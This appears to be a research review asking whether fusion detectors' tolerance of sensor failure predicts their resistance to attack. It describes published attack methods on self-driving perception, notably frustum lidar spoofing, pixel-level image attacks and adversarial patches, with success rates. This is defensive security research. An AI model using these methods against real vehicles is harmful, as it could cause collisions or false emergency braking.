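# Does tolerance of benign sensor failure predict how well camera–lidar fusion detectors resist attack?

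## Camera–lidar fusion detectors and the inference from failure to attack

A camera–lidar fusion detector is a neural network that combines camera images with laser range measurements and outputs 3D boxes around the cars, pedestrians and other objects near a vehicle. Developers of self-driving cars use both kinds of sensor, or modalities, because each is strong where the other is weak. Many fusion detectors keep working, though less accurately, when one sensor is degraded or missing. Some engineers conclude from this that an attacker who tampers with a single sensor cannot make the detector miss objects on the road.

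That conclusion links two distinct properties, tolerance of benign failure and robustness to attack. Benign failure is the unintentional loss or degradation of sensor data, caused for example by a dead camera, dirt on a lens or fog. A detector's tolerance is how much of its accuracy it keeps under benign failure. Its robustness to attack is how much accuracy it keeps under the most harmful input that an attacker with specified capabilities can produce. A single-modality attack alters one sensor's input and leaves the other's untouched.

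### What the sensors record and what the detector returns

A camera records a grid of coloured pixels. Colour, edges and texture make it fairly easy to tell a bus from a truck, but the pixels don't record distance. A lidar sends out laser beams and measures the distance to each surface that reflects them. Its output is a point cloud, a list of 3D positions with almost no information about appearance. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, describe a typical research vehicle with six cameras, each taking twelve 1600 × 900 images a second, and one spinning 32-beam lidar accurate to about 2 cm. The lidar points thin out quickly with distance, from up to 12,000 on an object 3 m away to about 100 at most on one 80 m away.

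Cameras and lidar also fail in different conditions, though not always. Wei, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors*, rate cameras as poor in rain and medium at night, and rate lidar higher in both conditions. They rate both sensors as poor in fog, so lidar can do little to compensate for the camera there.

For each object, the detector returns a box with a position, size, heading and usually a velocity, along with a class such as "pedestrian" and a detection score. The score is the detector's confidence in that box. Downstream software discards boxes whose score falls below a threshold, so a car can disappear from the output even though the network still responds to it weakly.

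### One car through a detector

Suppose a car stands 30 m ahead. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *BEVFusion*, built a detector at MIT in which its path is easy to follow. (Liang, Xie and colleagues (2022), at Peking University and Alibaba, gave their own detector the same name, *BEVFusion*; later authors tell the two apart as BEVFusion-MIT and BEVFusion-PKU.)

The detector sorts the lidar points reflected from the car into 3D cells 7.5 cm wide. A feature extractor, or backbone, turns the occupied cells into features, which are lists of numbers that summarise the local shape. The detector then flattens these features along the height axis onto a bird's-eye-view grid, a map of the ground seen from above. Because the lidar measured the distance, the car's features land in the right place on the map.

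The camera features take more work because the network has to estimate their distance. A second backbone reduces each image to a 32 × 88 grid of features, a few of which cover the car. For each feature, the network predicts a probability for each of 118 depths between 1 and 60 m, then places a copy of the feature at each depth along the camera's line of sight, scaled by that depth's probability. If the estimate is good, most of the weight for this car is near 30 m, with a little in front of and behind it. Six cameras give about two million such points per frame, which the detector pools into the cells of the bird's-eye-view grid.

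The detector now has a lidar map and a camera map of the same ground. It concatenates them, so that every cell holds the lidar numbers followed by the camera numbers. A few convolutional layers then mix neighbouring cells to make up for small misalignments. Finally, the detection head computes a heatmap for each class, with peaks at likely object centres, and estimates size, rotation and velocity.

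Besides concatenation, the other common way to fuse is attention, in which one set of features is combined with a weighted mixture of another set, with weights that depend on how well the features match. *TransFusion* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2022) starts with the lidar map. It computes a heatmap from the map, takes the highest local peaks as object candidates (usually called queries), and decodes each candidate into a provisional box. It then projects the provisional box for the car into the front image and uses attention to gather image features from around that spot. A small network turns the enriched candidate into a final box and class probabilities.

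TransFusion's detection score is the geometric mean of the candidate's heatmap value and its class probability. A heatmap value of 0.8 and a class probability of 0.2 give a score of 0.4. So even when lidar has detected the car with high confidence, the image features can still lower the box's score towards the threshold.

### Data-level, feature-level and decision-level fusion

Both detectors fuse at the level of features. Wei and colleagues give a compact definition of the alternatives. Write D₁ and D₂ for the raw data of the two sensors, E for the step that extracts features, H for the step that turns features into boxes, and G for the step that merges. The levels differ only in where G sits:

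| Level | Order of operations | What happens to the car |
|---|---|---|
| Data-level (early) | H(E(G(D₁, D₂))) | Each lidar point on the car receives information from the pixel it projects onto, and one detector processes the enriched points |
| Feature-level (intermediate) | H(G(E(D₁), E(D₂))) | Separate backbones extract features of the car, and the detector merges them before it predicts any final box |
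| Decision-level (late) | G(H(E(D₁)), H(E(D₂))) | Each sensor has its own detector and its own prediction for the car, and a rule merges the predictions |

Feature-level fusion is the most widely used. Data-level fusion wastes much of the image because, according to Liu and colleagues, fewer than 5% of camera features match a lidar point when the lidar has 32 beams. Decision-level fusion merges finished predictions, and *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) lists its methods as weighted averaging, selection by confidence, or fixed rules. It is the coarsest of the three and often the least accurate, but *DecoratingFusion* (2025) describes it as highly reliable because it can still run on one sensor.

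Researchers apply these labels less consistently than the formulas suggest. Frustum PointNet, an early detector, finds objects in the image and then searches the matching wedge of the point cloud. Wei and colleagues class it as data-level fusion, but Bai and colleagues class it as result-level fusion, at the opposite end of the scale. Checking what a detector does with its inputs is safer than relying on its label.

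The level matters for attacks because it settles how far a disturbance in one sensor can travel. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion Is Not Enough*, make the point with a toy network. Let a fused feature be a weighted sum of image features a and lidar features b:

c = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + v₁b₁ + v₂b₂ + v₃b₃

If an attacker shifts a₁ by Δ, then c shifts by w₁Δ. Every other fused feature that gives a₁ some weight also shifts, even though the lidar data are untouched. In a decision-level system, the lidar detector's own prediction would be unaffected, and the damage would depend on how the merging rule weighs the camera and lidar predictions. The toy network also covers sensor failure, since a dropped image whose features go to zero is the case Δ = −a₁, which is one of the shifts an attacker might cause.

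### How researchers measure accuracy

Most of the relevant experiments use nuScenes, a dataset published by Caesar and colleagues. It contains 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long and labelled with human-checked 3D boxes twice a second. Researchers train on 700 scenes and usually report results on 150 validation scenes, which contain 6,019 labelled moments according to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026).

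The main score is mean average precision, or mAP. A predicted box counts as correct if its centre is close enough, on the ground plane, to the centre of a real object of the same class. Average precision summarises, across all score thresholds, what share of the boxes are correct and what share of the objects the detector finds. The benchmark computes average precision for each of ten classes at each of four distance limits (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m), and mAP is the mean of these values. A box that misses the centre of a car by 1.5 m therefore counts as correct only under the 2 m and 4 m limits.

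The nuScenes detection score, NDS, adds the quality of the boxes:

NDS = (1/10) × [5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))]

The sum covers five average errors, in position, size, heading, velocity and attributes (such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing). The best entry in the 2019 nuScenes challenge had an mAP of 0.528 and errors of 0.30, 0.25, 0.38, 0.25 and 0.14, giving an NDS of about 0.63. Papers usually multiply both scores by 100. Good fusion detectors then score around 70 mAP. BEVFusion-MIT reached 70.2 on the test scenes in 2022, and *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports 70.6 for a newer design.

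NDS can overstate the performance of a detector that has started to miss objects. Its five errors count only boxes that matched a real object, so a missed car doesn't lower that half of the score unless the detector misses nearly the whole class. When Liang and colleagues cut the lidar's view to the front half, one lidar-only detector lost more than half of its mAP but little more than a quarter of its NDS. mAP is therefore the better measure of whether a sensor problem can blind a detector. But mAP averages over thousands of objects, and an attacker may care about only one, so attack studies often report the detection score of a single target as well.

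### Which sensor the detector can lose

The lidar contributes more to detection than the cameras do. Liang and colleagues trained each half of one version of their detector separately and measured 22.7 mAP for the camera half, 64.9 for the lidar half and 67.9 for the two together. A detector with that balance loses little accuracy when its cameras fail and much more when its lidar fails.

Architecture can make the imbalance worse. If object candidates come from lidar alone, an object without lidar points never becomes a candidate to which image features can be attached, even if it is clearly visible in the image. Liang and colleagues criticized the fusion methods of the time for using lidar points or lidar-based proposals to select image features, which left them without meaningful output when the lidar failed. They argued that the model for each sensor should keep working whether or not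 the other sensor is present, so they built BEVFusion-PKU with two independent streams.

TransFusion is the standard example of this dependence, though critics slightly overstate it. In *MultiCorrupt*, Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found it exceptionally sensitive to damaged lidar data and blamed its use of candidates drawn solely from the point cloud. Bai and colleagues had partly addressed this problem by averaging the lidar heatmap with a second heatmap that includes image features. But the second heatmap uses lidar features to place the image features on the ground, so the camera still cannot produce candidates independently of the lidar. Cheng and colleagues note that, by contrast, both BEVFusion models take their candidates from the fused map, and the detector UVTR uses candidates fixed during training, which depend on neither sensor's current data.

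The same design, however, makes TransFusion very tolerant of losing camera input. The detector produces provisional boxes before it uses any image features, and when Bai and colleagues set the features of all six images to zero, mAP fell only from 65.6 to 61.7. A claim that a detector works without a sensor therefore applies only to a particular sensor, and any conclusion about attacks has to name the same one.

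### The inference, and two meanings of "predicts"

The inference under test fits in one sentence: the detector still works without this sensor, so corrupting this sensor cannot blind it.

Versions of the inference from failure to attack are old and common. Caesar and colleagues grouped sabotage with failure when they introduced nuScenes, citing earlier work suggesting that multiple sensors "provide redundancy in the face of sabotage, failure, adverse conditions" and blind spots. Cheng and colleagues describe fusion as a generally recognised defence against adversarial attacks, and set out to challenge that view with attacks on the camera alone. The inference helps support the broader redundancy argument that a system is safe because a second sensor covers for the first.

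A detector that can find a car with lidar alone can tolerate losing its camera, but this doesn't show that it can resist every attack on the camera. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of physical attacks on sensors, distinguish attacks that make a measurement unavailable from attacks that produce a wrong measurement that seems legitimate. A test with the camera switched off imitates only the first kind.

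Whether tolerance predicts robustness depends on what "predicts" means. For one detector with its lidar intact, let T be its accuracy when the camera input is missing, and R its accuracy under the most harmful images the attacker can produce.

As a guarantee, the claim means that R for that single detector is no lower than T, give or take a small margin. An engineer who measured 61.7 mAP with the cameras off could then enter 61.7 in a safety case as the minimum under any camera attack. If the attacker can also switch the cameras off, R cannot be higher than T, since switching them off is one of the attacker's options. The guarantee then means that no other option lowers mAP further, give or take the same margin.

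If the claim is read as a ranking, sorting a group of detectors by T should give roughly the same order as sorting them by R. This would still be useful because failure tests are easy to run, while an attack test usually needs a fresh optimisation against each model. A developer could pick the more tolerant of two detectors and expect it to be the more robust one, but would not know the minimum robustness of either.

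Evidence can support one reading and refute the other. For example, three detectors could have T values of 60, 50 and 40 mAP. If their R values are 30, 20 and 10, the guarantee fails for all three, but T still ranks them in the correct order of R. If the attacker cannot black out the whole image and has only a small adversarial patch, a printed pattern computed to make a detector fail when a camera captures it, the R values could instead be 62, 63 and 64. The guarantee then holds for all three detectors, but T ranks them in reverse order of R.

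The readings also take different amounts of data to test. A single detector, measured under both sensor failure and attack, is enough to disprove the guarantee. Testing the ranking requires many detectors measured under matching conditions, and such data are scarce. Beemelmanns and colleagues tested five fusion detectors under sensor corruption, Cheng and colleagues attacked six, and the two sets have at most three in common. Three detectors can be ranked in only six ways, so two unrelated rankings would agree completely one time in six.

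## What tests of benign sensor failure measure

Switching off the cameras is the simplest failure test, but real vehicles also meet dirt, fog, loose sensor mountings and lidars that return too few points. Benchmarks simulate such problems with a set of corruptions. Their designers choose the types and severities in advance, but details such as which lidar points disappear are random. Researchers apply each corruption to the nuScenes validation data and run the detector on the result. They measure tolerance as the detector's average accuracy across the corruptions.

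### Tolerance as an average

Beemelmanns and colleagues give a formula for this average in their benchmark, MultiCorrupt, and call the result resistance ability. Let M(c, s) be a detector's score under corruption c at severity s, and M(clean) its score on undamaged data. Then

RA(c, s) = M(c, s) / M(clean)

RA(c) is the mean of RA(c, s) over three severities, and the mean resistance ability, mRA, is the mean of RA(c) over ten corruptions. The published values use NDS as the score.

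The detector CMT, for example, has a clean NDS of 72.9. When the benchmark cuts the lidar from 32 beams to 16, 8 and 4, CMT's RA(c) is 0.786, so its NDS averages about 57.3 over the three levels. Its other nine RA(c) values are 0.937 (brightness), 0.948 (darkness), 0.806 (fog), 0.974 (missing camera frames), 0.841 (motion blur), 0.925 (fewer lidar points), 0.833 (snow), 0.809 (spatial misalignment) and 0.788 (temporal misalignment). The ten values average 0.865, which is CMT's mRA.

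Each corruption has the same weight in this sum, however often it occurs on the road. A different list of corruptions or different weights would give the same detector a different tolerance.

### Seven failures and a standard for fusion

Yu, Tao and colleagues, in *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, simulated seven failures that they had collected from real driving:

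- **Limited lidar field of view:** only points from a forward sector 180° or 120° wide remain, or no points at all.
- **Lidar object failure:** points on an object vanish with a probability of 0.5, as can happen with a wet black car that reflects too little light.
- **Missing cameras:** one camera goes dark, or all except the front one.
- **Lens occlusion:** photographed mud splashes cover parts of the images.
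- **Spatial misalignment:** each camera's calibration is off by 1° to 5° and up to 1 cm.
- **Stuck lidar** and **stuck camera** (two cases): half of one sensor's frames repeat an earlier frame.

nuScenes-R and Waymo-R are versions of nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset with these failures added. The tests covered four fusion detectors (PointAugmenting, MVX-Net, TransFusion and, on nuScenes-R only, BEVFusion-PKU), the lidar-only CenterPoint and the camera-only DETR3D.

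Lidar failures reduced detection accuracy far more than camera failures did. On nuScenes-R, the four fusion detectors kept 43% to 47% of their mAP on average when the lidar failed, and 73% to 98% when the camera failed. With no lidar points, PointAugmenting, MVX-Net and TransFusion scored 0 mAP on both datasets, even though the camera images were intact.

TransFusion's average of 29.4 mAP under lidar failure leaves out its score of zero for total lidar loss, which appears in a separate table. The average covers only a stuck lidar (33.4), a 120° field of view (20.3) and object failure (34.6). An engineer who read only the summary would conclude that TransFusion keeps 44% of its mAP under lidar failure, without learning that its mAP can fall to zero.

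The averaging alone can also change the overall score. Yu and colleagues reported the same seven nuScenes-R scores for TransFusion in the 2022 and published versions of the same paper, but the overall average was 52.8 mAP in the 2022 version and 50.2 in the published one.

Dividing a detector's score under failure by its clean score can also favour a weak detector. Across the seven failures, PointAugmenting's mAP fell from 46.9 to an average of 31.9, while MVX-Net's fell from 61.0 to 37.7. PointAugmenting therefore kept a larger share of its clean score (68% against 62%), even though MVX-Net was more accurate under failure.

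Yu and colleagues also proposed a standard that doesn't depend on an average. When one sensor fails, a fusion detector should do no worse than a detector built for the other sensor alone. In 2022 they had concluded from this standard that fusion networks that fall short should be replaced by two separate networks, one per sensor, with a final step that merges their boxes.

Few of their own results meet the standard. DETR3D reaches 34.9 mAP with intact cameras and no lidar, so a fusion detector with a damaged lidar should score at least that. Of the twelve scores from four detectors under three lidar failures, only two do: MVX-Net with a stuck lidar (35.2) and BEVFusion-PKU under object failure (39.2). For camera failures, the threshold is CenterPoint's 56.8. TransFusion and BEVFusion-PKU beat it in all four camera cases, while MVX-Net and PointAugmenting fall below it in all four. With only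 the front camera left, MVX-Net fell from 61.0 to 17.5 mAP, so fusion detectors can depend on cameras as well as on lidar.

In the 2022 version, Yu and colleagues suspected that camera information has little effect on TransFusion, since adding images raises its NDS by only about 1.5 points. That may be why TransFusion tolerates camera failures well. A tolerance score doesn't distinguish a detector that makes little use of a sensor from one that compensates well for its loss.

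### Ranking five detectors on MultiCorrupt

MultiCorrupt includes more corruptions. Three affect only the cameras (brightness, darkness and missing frames), two affect only the lidar (fewer points and fewer beams), and five affect both (fog, snow, motion blur and two kinds of misalignment). At the three severity levels, fog cuts visibility to 300, 150 and 50 m, and the point-reduction test removes 70%, 80% and 90% of lidar points. No corruption removes all the cameras or the whole lidar, so the benchmark measures tolerance of degradation and provides little evidence about complete loss.

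Beemelmanns and colleagues tested five detectors and reported the first two columns of figures below. The second column compares each detector's NDS under corruption with that of BEVFusion-MIT, averaged over the ten corruption types. The last two columns are averages of the detectors' resistance abilities over the corruptions that affect only one sensor.

| Detector | mRA | NDS relative to BEVFusion-MIT | Camera-only corruptions | Lidar-only corruptions |
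|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMT | 0.865 | +7.2% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| SparseFusion | 0.834 | +3.0% | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.830 | baseline | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| TransFusion | 0.824 | −1.7% | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.795 | −7.2% | 0.91 | 0.77 |

CMT ranks first overall because of its results under lidar corruption, but it has the lowest resistance ability of the five detectors under brightness changes. Without DeepInteraction, the ranking of the other four under camera corruption is the reverse of their ranking under lidar corruption. Someone worried about camera attacks would therefore choose a different detector by camera score than by overall score.

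Beemelmanns and colleagues explain their results by how early and how tightly each detector links its two inputs. In their account, DeepInteraction's image and lidar features interact early and with equal importance, so noise in either one reaches the other. SparseFusion has a separate detection branch for each sensor and exchanges little information between them, which limits the spread of noise. CMT also gives the sensors equal importance, but keeps their features separate until the object candidates draw on both. BEVFusion-MIT relies on projection matrices early on, which makes it sensitive to misalignment.

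These explanations are plausible, but five detectors that differ in backbone, fusion method and training can't establish them. CMT has both separate features and special training for missing sensors, so we can't tell from the table which of the two explains its lead. The point about projection matrices fits the scores only loosely, since TransFusion scored 0.685 under spatial misalignment, below BEVFusion-MIT's 0.705.

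A later test also suggests that separate branches may not be enough protection. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, removed the lidar from seven fusion detectors that had not been trained for missing sensors. None scored above 0.1 mAP. SparseFusion, which ranked second on MultiCorrupt, scored 0.0, as did BEVFusion-PKU, despite its two independent streams. A camera stream that can run alone is of little use if the layers after it were never trained to detect objects without lidar features.

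### Masked-modal training

*Cross Modal Transformer* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes CMT, a detector that takes in image and lidar features as two sets of tokens, each token carrying an encoding of its position in 3D space. Object candidates start from positions learned in training, not from lidar peaks, and gather information from all the tokens through attention. The design doesn't require lidar, but after ordinary training CMT scored 0 mAP on images alone.

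Ordinary training always supplies data from both sensors, so the network can take positions from the lidar, which measures them directly, and is never penalised for failing to infer them from images. Masked-modal training withholds one sensor in some samples. Yan and colleagues trained CMT with both sensors in half of its samples, only the cameras in a quarter and only the lidar in a quarter. The same weights had to produce boxes in all three situations, and the detector needs no modification when a sensor is absent at test time.

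The effect was largest without lidar, where mAP rose from 0 to 38.3. Without cameras it rose from 48.7 to 61.7, and accuracy with both sensors rose slightly, from 69.1 to 70.3.

Yan and colleagues appear to have swapped the two sensors in their text, where they attribute an NDS drop of 4.8 points to missing lidar and one of 28.2 to missing cameras. In their table, NDS falls from 72.9 to 44.7 without lidar, a loss of 28.2 points, and to 68.1 without cameras, a loss of 4.8.

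With masked training, CMT nearly meets the standard of doing no worse than a detector that uses only the surviving sensor. Yan and colleagues also trained single-sensor versions of CMT, which reached 40.6 mAP with cameras and 62.4 with lidar. The fusion detector scores 2.3 points lower when only the cameras work and 0.7 points lower when only the lidar works.

*Robust Multimodal 3D Object Detection via Modality-Agnostic Decoding and Proximity-based Modality Ensemble* (Cha, Joo and colleagues, 2024) closed that gap with MEFormer, a detector that builds on CMT. For every training sample, one shared decoder processes the object candidates with both sensors, with lidar alone and with cameras alone, rather than with a randomly chosen combination, and the training loss counts the errors of all three passes. MEFormer reaches 42.5 mAP without lidar and 63.6 without cameras, both better than CMT's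 dedicated single-sensor versions.

Published results differ on how well masked training works on other designs. Yan and colleagues applied it to BEVFusion-MIT and measured 68 mAP with both sensors, 63 without cameras and 32 without lidar. Zhang and colleagues trained the same detector with CMT's masking proportions and got 56.1, 44.1 and 12.1. By their figures, masked training did harm, because without it the detector scored 66.9 with both sensors and 56.2 without cameras. Differences in the training schedule may explain much of the difference between the two sets of results, because Zhang and colleagues found their own detector extremely sensitive to the order in which they trained its parts.

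### Results from 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work still removes sensors at random during training, but adds a component that controls how much the detector relies on each sensor. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion*, gave their detector MoME three decoders, one each for camera features, lidar features and both together. A small router sends each object candidate to one decoder based on the features around it. To train the router, they dropped a sensor at random and labelled the decoder for the remaining sensor as the right choice. They report gains over CMT of 4.2 mAP without lidar, 1.9 without cameras and 6.7 with a 120° lidar view. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the first two gains are smaller, at 2.8 and 0.4.

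Zhao, Zheng and Li (2026) use the same three-way choice in *SARFusion* and add an estimate of overall scene conditions, such as weather and time of day, to guide the router. Their detector scores 71.1 mAP on clean validation data, and they report improvements in fog, snow, rain and strong sunlight.

Zhang and colleagues worked on BEVFusion-type detectors, which had scored zero without lidar. They added Grace-BEV, which includes an image pathway that needs no lidar. They train this pathway first, on cameras alone, then train the parts that combine it with lidar, and finally adjust everything together, removing sensors at random in the last two stages. With Grace-BEV, BEVFusion-MIT scored 32.8 mAP without lidar, about the same as the 32.6 of the camera-only detector they had started from. When they trained the same design in a single stage, it reached only 4.8.

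The table collects mAP on the nuScenes validation scenes.

| Detector and training | Both sensors | No cameras | No lidar | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMT, ordinary | 69.1 | 48.7 | 0.0 | Yan and colleagues |
| CMT, masked-modal | 70.3 | 61.7 | 38.3 | Yan and colleagues |
| MEFormer | 71.5 | 63.6 | 42.5 | Cha and colleagues |
| MoME | 70.3 | 61.4 | 40.6 | Zhang and colleagues |
| BEVFusion-MIT, ordinary | 66.9 | 56.2 | 0.0 | Zhang and colleagues |
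| BEVFusion-MIT with Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 63.6 | 32.8 | Zhang and colleagues |

*MambaFusion* (2026) reports the largest share of clean mAP kept without lidar, at 67.3%, compared with 59% for MEFormer. Without cameras, its detector keeps 85.2%. A fusion detector can now still detect objects after total loss of the lidar, though its accuracy falls by about a third or more.

Partial damage is a somewhat different problem from total loss. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) makes this distinction, and aims to restore usable evidence in a damaged input without trying to reconstruct an absent sensor. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) adds a fusion module to BEVFusion to handle both cases, and reports state-of-the-art results on MultiCorrupt for extreme weather and sensor failure.

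In *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tried to make a detector tolerate sensor failure through architecture alone. Their network separates the features that camera and lidar share from those specific to each, so that the shared features from one sensor can replace those from the other. Trained only on clean data, it scored 22.8 mAP with a single lidar beam left, compared with 11.3 for BEVFusion-MIT, and 29.6 with a 120° lidar view, compared with 22.0. When they added narrowed views to the training, the 120° score rose to 45.2, a gain about twice as large as the one from the new architecture.

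### Tolerance of which failures?

If training on sensor failures matters that much, a tolerance score partly measures how closely the training resembled the test. Zhang and colleagues varied which sensor they removed during training. When they never removed the lidar, Grace-BEV scored 5.2 mAP in tests without lidar. When they never removed the cameras, it scored 34.8 mAP in tests without cameras, far below the 63.6 it reached with balanced training. A plain BEVFusion-MIT trained without any sensor failures scored 56.2 in the same test, so training for one failure can apparently make a detector less tolerant of another.

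Yu and colleagues found a milder version of this in 2022 when they fine-tuned MVX-Net on a mixture of their simulated failures. Its average mAP under camera failure and misalignment rose from 44.3 to 49.1, but its average under lidar failure fell from 26.4 to 24.6, even though the mixture included lidar failures.

Some tolerance does, however, transfer to failures outside the training set. Masked training removes whole sensors, yet it also helps with partial lidar loss. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, CMT, which was trained this way, scored 64.8 mAP under lidar object failure, while the seven detectors without such training scored between 33.7 and 41.7.

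It transfers less clearly to weather, where even the ranking of detectors differs between benchmarks. In MultiCorrupt's fog, CMT keeps more of its accuracy than BEVFusion-MIT (0.806 against 0.752). In the fog simulated by Zhang and colleagues, BEVFusion-MIT scores higher than CMT at all five severities, with 50.0 mAP against 47.0 at the most severe.

The two benchmarks' results differ most for snow. BEVFusion-MIT scored 56.4 mAP when Ding and colleagues applied heavy snow to both sensors, which barely tested the detector's limits. It scored 0.5 mAP at the highest of Zhang and colleagues' five snow levels, which also puts false points into the lidar data. That level goes far past the detector's limits, and every detector Zhang and colleagues tested, including Grace-BEV, fell below 3 mAP.

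A longer list of corruptions makes the average less dependent on any one simulation, but the average still depends on which simulations researchers chose. The benchmark nuScenes-C, by Dong and colleagues, has 27 corruptions in five groups: weather, sensor, motion, object and alignment. *DepthFusion* (2025) reports that the light version of its detector averages 63.07 mAP on this benchmark, 6.68 points below its clean score. That is a high tolerance by any of these measures.

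### Place, moment and content

In all of these tests, nobody tailors the failure to the detector or the scene. Mud lands on a random part of the lens, and the objects that lose lidar points are chosen at random. An attacker would remove points from the pedestrian in the vehicle's path, and missing that one pedestrian would hardly change mAP.

The timing of the failures is also random. At its highest severity, MultiCorrupt drops each camera frame with a probability of 0.6, independently of the others. The chance that one camera loses a given run of ten frames is 0.6 to the power of ten, or about 0.6%. An attacker who wants to blind the camera while the car approaches a crossing can cause that sequence every time.

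Tests of benign sensor failure simulate damage using weather models, noise generators and photographs of dirt. They don't use the detector's output to adjust the damage so that it causes more errors. Suppose only one of a thousand random mud patterns makes a detector miss a car it would otherwise find. That pattern lowers the detection rate for the car by 0.1 percentage points, so the benchmark shows almost perfect tolerance. An attacker who can find the pattern and put it on the lens can hide the car whenever it appears in the same view.

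## What attacks on fusion detectors measure

Tolerance is an average over random damage, whereas robustness to attack is a minimum over the inputs that an attacker could choose. Let S(x) be the set of inputs that the attacker could substitute for scene x, and A(x′) the detector's accuracy on input x′. Then

R = average over scenes x of [minimum of A(x′) over all x′ in S(x)]

Adding an allowed change to S(x) can lower the robustness R or leave it the same, but can't raise it. A detector's robustness is therefore defined only for a particular set of allowed changes.

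The formula lets the attacker tailor the change to each scene. A printed patch or a physical object has to work wherever it appears, so the attacker commits to one change d, and the minimum moves outside the average:

R(universal) = minimum over d of [average over scenes x of A(x with d)]

For the same set of changes, this value is never lower than R. If one pattern hides a car only in scene 1 and another hides it only in scene 2, an attacker who can switch patterns hides the car in both scenes, but an attacker limited to one pattern hides it in only one scene.

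Most studies report an attack success rate instead of R. For attacks that hide objects, this is the share of objects detected before the attack that the detector misses during it. For attacks that create false objects, it is usually the share of attempts that produce a false box.

### Sensor, size, knowledge and goal

Four choices make up an attack study's threat model, and a success rate means little without them.

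Attacks on fusion detectors differ in which sensors they affect. Cheng and colleagues, for example, attacked only the cameras. Stickers change an object's colours but not its shape, so they barely affect lidar. A laser aimed at the lidar can add false points, and a change to an object's shape affects both sensors.

An attack's success also depends on how large a change the attacker can make. Researchers may limit the number of false lidar points, the area of a patch or the distance that a surface can move. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, altered the shape of a digital traffic cone so that a driving system would miss it. When each point on the surface could move up to 2 cm along each axis, the cone went undetected in all 100 test scenes. With a limit of 1 cm the success rate was 93%, and with 0.5 cm it was 76%.

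An attacker's knowledge of the model determines which harmful inputs they can find. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its learned weights, and can calculate which small changes to the input lower a detection score fastest. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the model's internals. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture without the weights.

Finally, attacks differ in their goals. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on lidar perception, sorts attacks on fusion systems into those that inject, remove or move an object and those that change its class. An attacker may also try to lower mAP across the whole scene. Removing a car from the detector's output can lead to a collision, while injecting a fake one can cause needless emergency braking.

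### Changing only the image

In *Sensor Adversarial Traits* (2021), Park, Liu and colleagues attacked AVOD, a feature-level fusion detector, by altering only its camera image. They used recordings from KITTI, a driving dataset older than nuScenes, and assumed a white-box attacker who could alter any pixel. Their method penalised large changes but set no fixed limit on them. In 3,000 samples, it hid 94% of the 10,920 vehicles that AVOD had detected, and 97% of the pedestrians and cyclists. It also made AVOD detect nonexistent vehicles, with a success rate of 89%, even though the researchers discarded candidate boxes that contained no lidar points.

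A single patch that had to work on every vehicle hid 64% of them. Patches of random noise in the same places hid none.

AVOD relies mainly on lidar, which makes these results more surprising. Park and colleagues paired the lidar points from each of 600 scenes with the images from each of the others, giving about 360,000 mostly mismatched inputs. AVOD still placed 91% of the boxes correctly according to the lidar. Yet the attack hid 94% of vehicles with much smaller changes to the correct image, so an engineer who ran only the mismatch test would underestimate the harm that changing the image can do.

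Park and colleagues retrained AVOD with a standard set of image corruptions applied to every training image, but this lowered the attack's success rate at hiding vehicles only from 94% to 92%. A design by Kim and Ghosh, meant to protect fusion models against noise in a single sensor, lowered the rate to 80%. Adversarial training, which includes attacked inputs in the training data, lowered it to 63% but also reduced accuracy on clean data.

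All of this evidence is digital and comes from one detector. Nobody printed the patch or photographed it with a real camera.

### False lidar points that match the camera view

*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested an attacker who had no access to the camera or the model and could only add lidar points, up to the 200 that earlier work had demonstrated. The first attacks were naive, placing the points without regard to the image. They created false objects less than 5% of the time on three fusion detectors, AVOD, Frustum PointNet and Frustum ConvNet. A fourth, EPNet, was more vulnerable, perhaps because nearly 40% of its detections are false even without an attack.

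They then placed the points in front of or behind a real car, along the camera's line of sight to it. Because the image doesn't record distance, a car in it is compatible with lidar points anywhere along that line. The car's outline in the image, extended into the distance, forms a pyramid-shaped region called a frustum, which gives the frustum attack its name. The attacker needs to know only roughly where the real car is.

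In one example, a car 25 m away had 238 genuine lidar points. After the researchers added 20 false points about 7 m behind it, Frustum PointNet placed its box around the false points and missed the real car.

Hallyburton and colleagues simulated more than 75 million such cases on KITTI, covering four fusion detectors and three lidar-only ones. They called a car attackable if at least one combination of point count and distance produced the intended error. When that error was a false object, nearly 100% of cars between 15 and 60 m away were attackable on every detector, though the share dipped beyond 40 m for Frustum ConvNet. At 35 m, the attack could also hide about half of the real cars from every detector except EPNet.

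"Attackable" follows the definition of robustness closely because it counts the worst result in a set, but it doesn't give an attacker's chance of success on a single attempt. If each of 60 combinations worked independently 5% of the time, at least one would work on 95% of cars. The naive attacks have a separate success rate for each point count, so the difference in counting may explain some of the gap between 5% and 100%. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since in one tracking test with 65 false points per attempt, eight of ten attempts produced detections that the tracking software accepted as a moving car.

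The physical evidence is more limited. The researchers used a real lidar and placed clusters of false points at chosen distances behind a target car, but the lidar and the attacking device were both stationary. They also tested Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in a simulator. They added false points to recorded sensor data and replayed the resulting control commands, and the simulated car made an unnecessary emergency stop in its lane.

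Both studies tested AVOD on KITTI, though not necessarily with the same trained weights. Their results show that an attack's success rate depends strongly on the threat model.

| Change to AVOD's input | What the attacker knows | Goal | Success rate |
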